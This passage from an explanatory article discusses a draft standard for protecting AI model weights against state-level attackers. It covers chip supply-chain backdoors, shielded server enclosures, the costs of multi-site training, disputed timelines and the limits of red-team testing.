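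Suppliers are a risk because many of the other protections depend on the chip. According to the draft, an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all of those protections. The draft requires traffic between two company sites to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. This approach is harder to apply to AI chips, because the company has to trust the particular chip that decrypts the weights. The draft recommends inspecting hardware, for example with X-rays, and testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, though a sample could miss a backdoor present in only a few chips.

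An intruder with physical access to the servers doesn't need to go through the network. The draft borrows from US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms, which ban wireless devices and require two sets of interlocking doors at the entrance. It also requires metal enclosures around the servers that hold the weights, because computers give off faint radio signals that a state might be able to interpret. The enclosures should weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

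Experts disagree about whether precautions like these are worth the money. In RAND's discussions of algorithmic insights, some specialists in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether shielding was needed, while most of those with an intelligence background thought it essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks the others have never seen, but they have worked in organisations that could spend far more on secrecy than a company can.

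### Costs and unfinished parts

Developers sometimes want to spread a training run across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the strictest measures in their draft might make this impossible, because each Weight Enclave has to stay in one building and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. They suggest that some kinds of multi-site training could continue with one exchange of drives a day, but call the idea speculative.

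They may relax the rule if someone can show that long-distance connections are safe enough against a state. That would make SL5 cheaper, but a fast connection between enclaves would also give an intruder in one of them a route to the next. RAND found a similar tension among its experts over insights. The experts generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth it for a particular company.

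The timetable is uncertain too. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, while *AI Security Priorities* refers to a timeline of five years or more, which means 2031 at the earliest. Three of that paper's authors also appear in the draft's acknowledgements, so the difference is not simply between supporters of the project and outsiders. The earlier date is a goal that depends on chips that do not yet exist. The later date is probably safer for forecasting, and it would leave several generations of models with weaker protection.

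A company that built all of this would still have trouble proving it worked. The draft lets the company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, and includes a question about whether such a certificate means much. *AI Security Priorities* says that no commercial red team can fully simulate the most capable states. It recommends giving testers some of what a state might already have, such as an employee's credentials, access to the building, and a position on the network that they would otherwise need a zero-day to reach. It also suggests that government red teams with access to intelligence could do better. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from stricter requirements, but what they say about commercial red teams also admits a limit of Irregular's own services.
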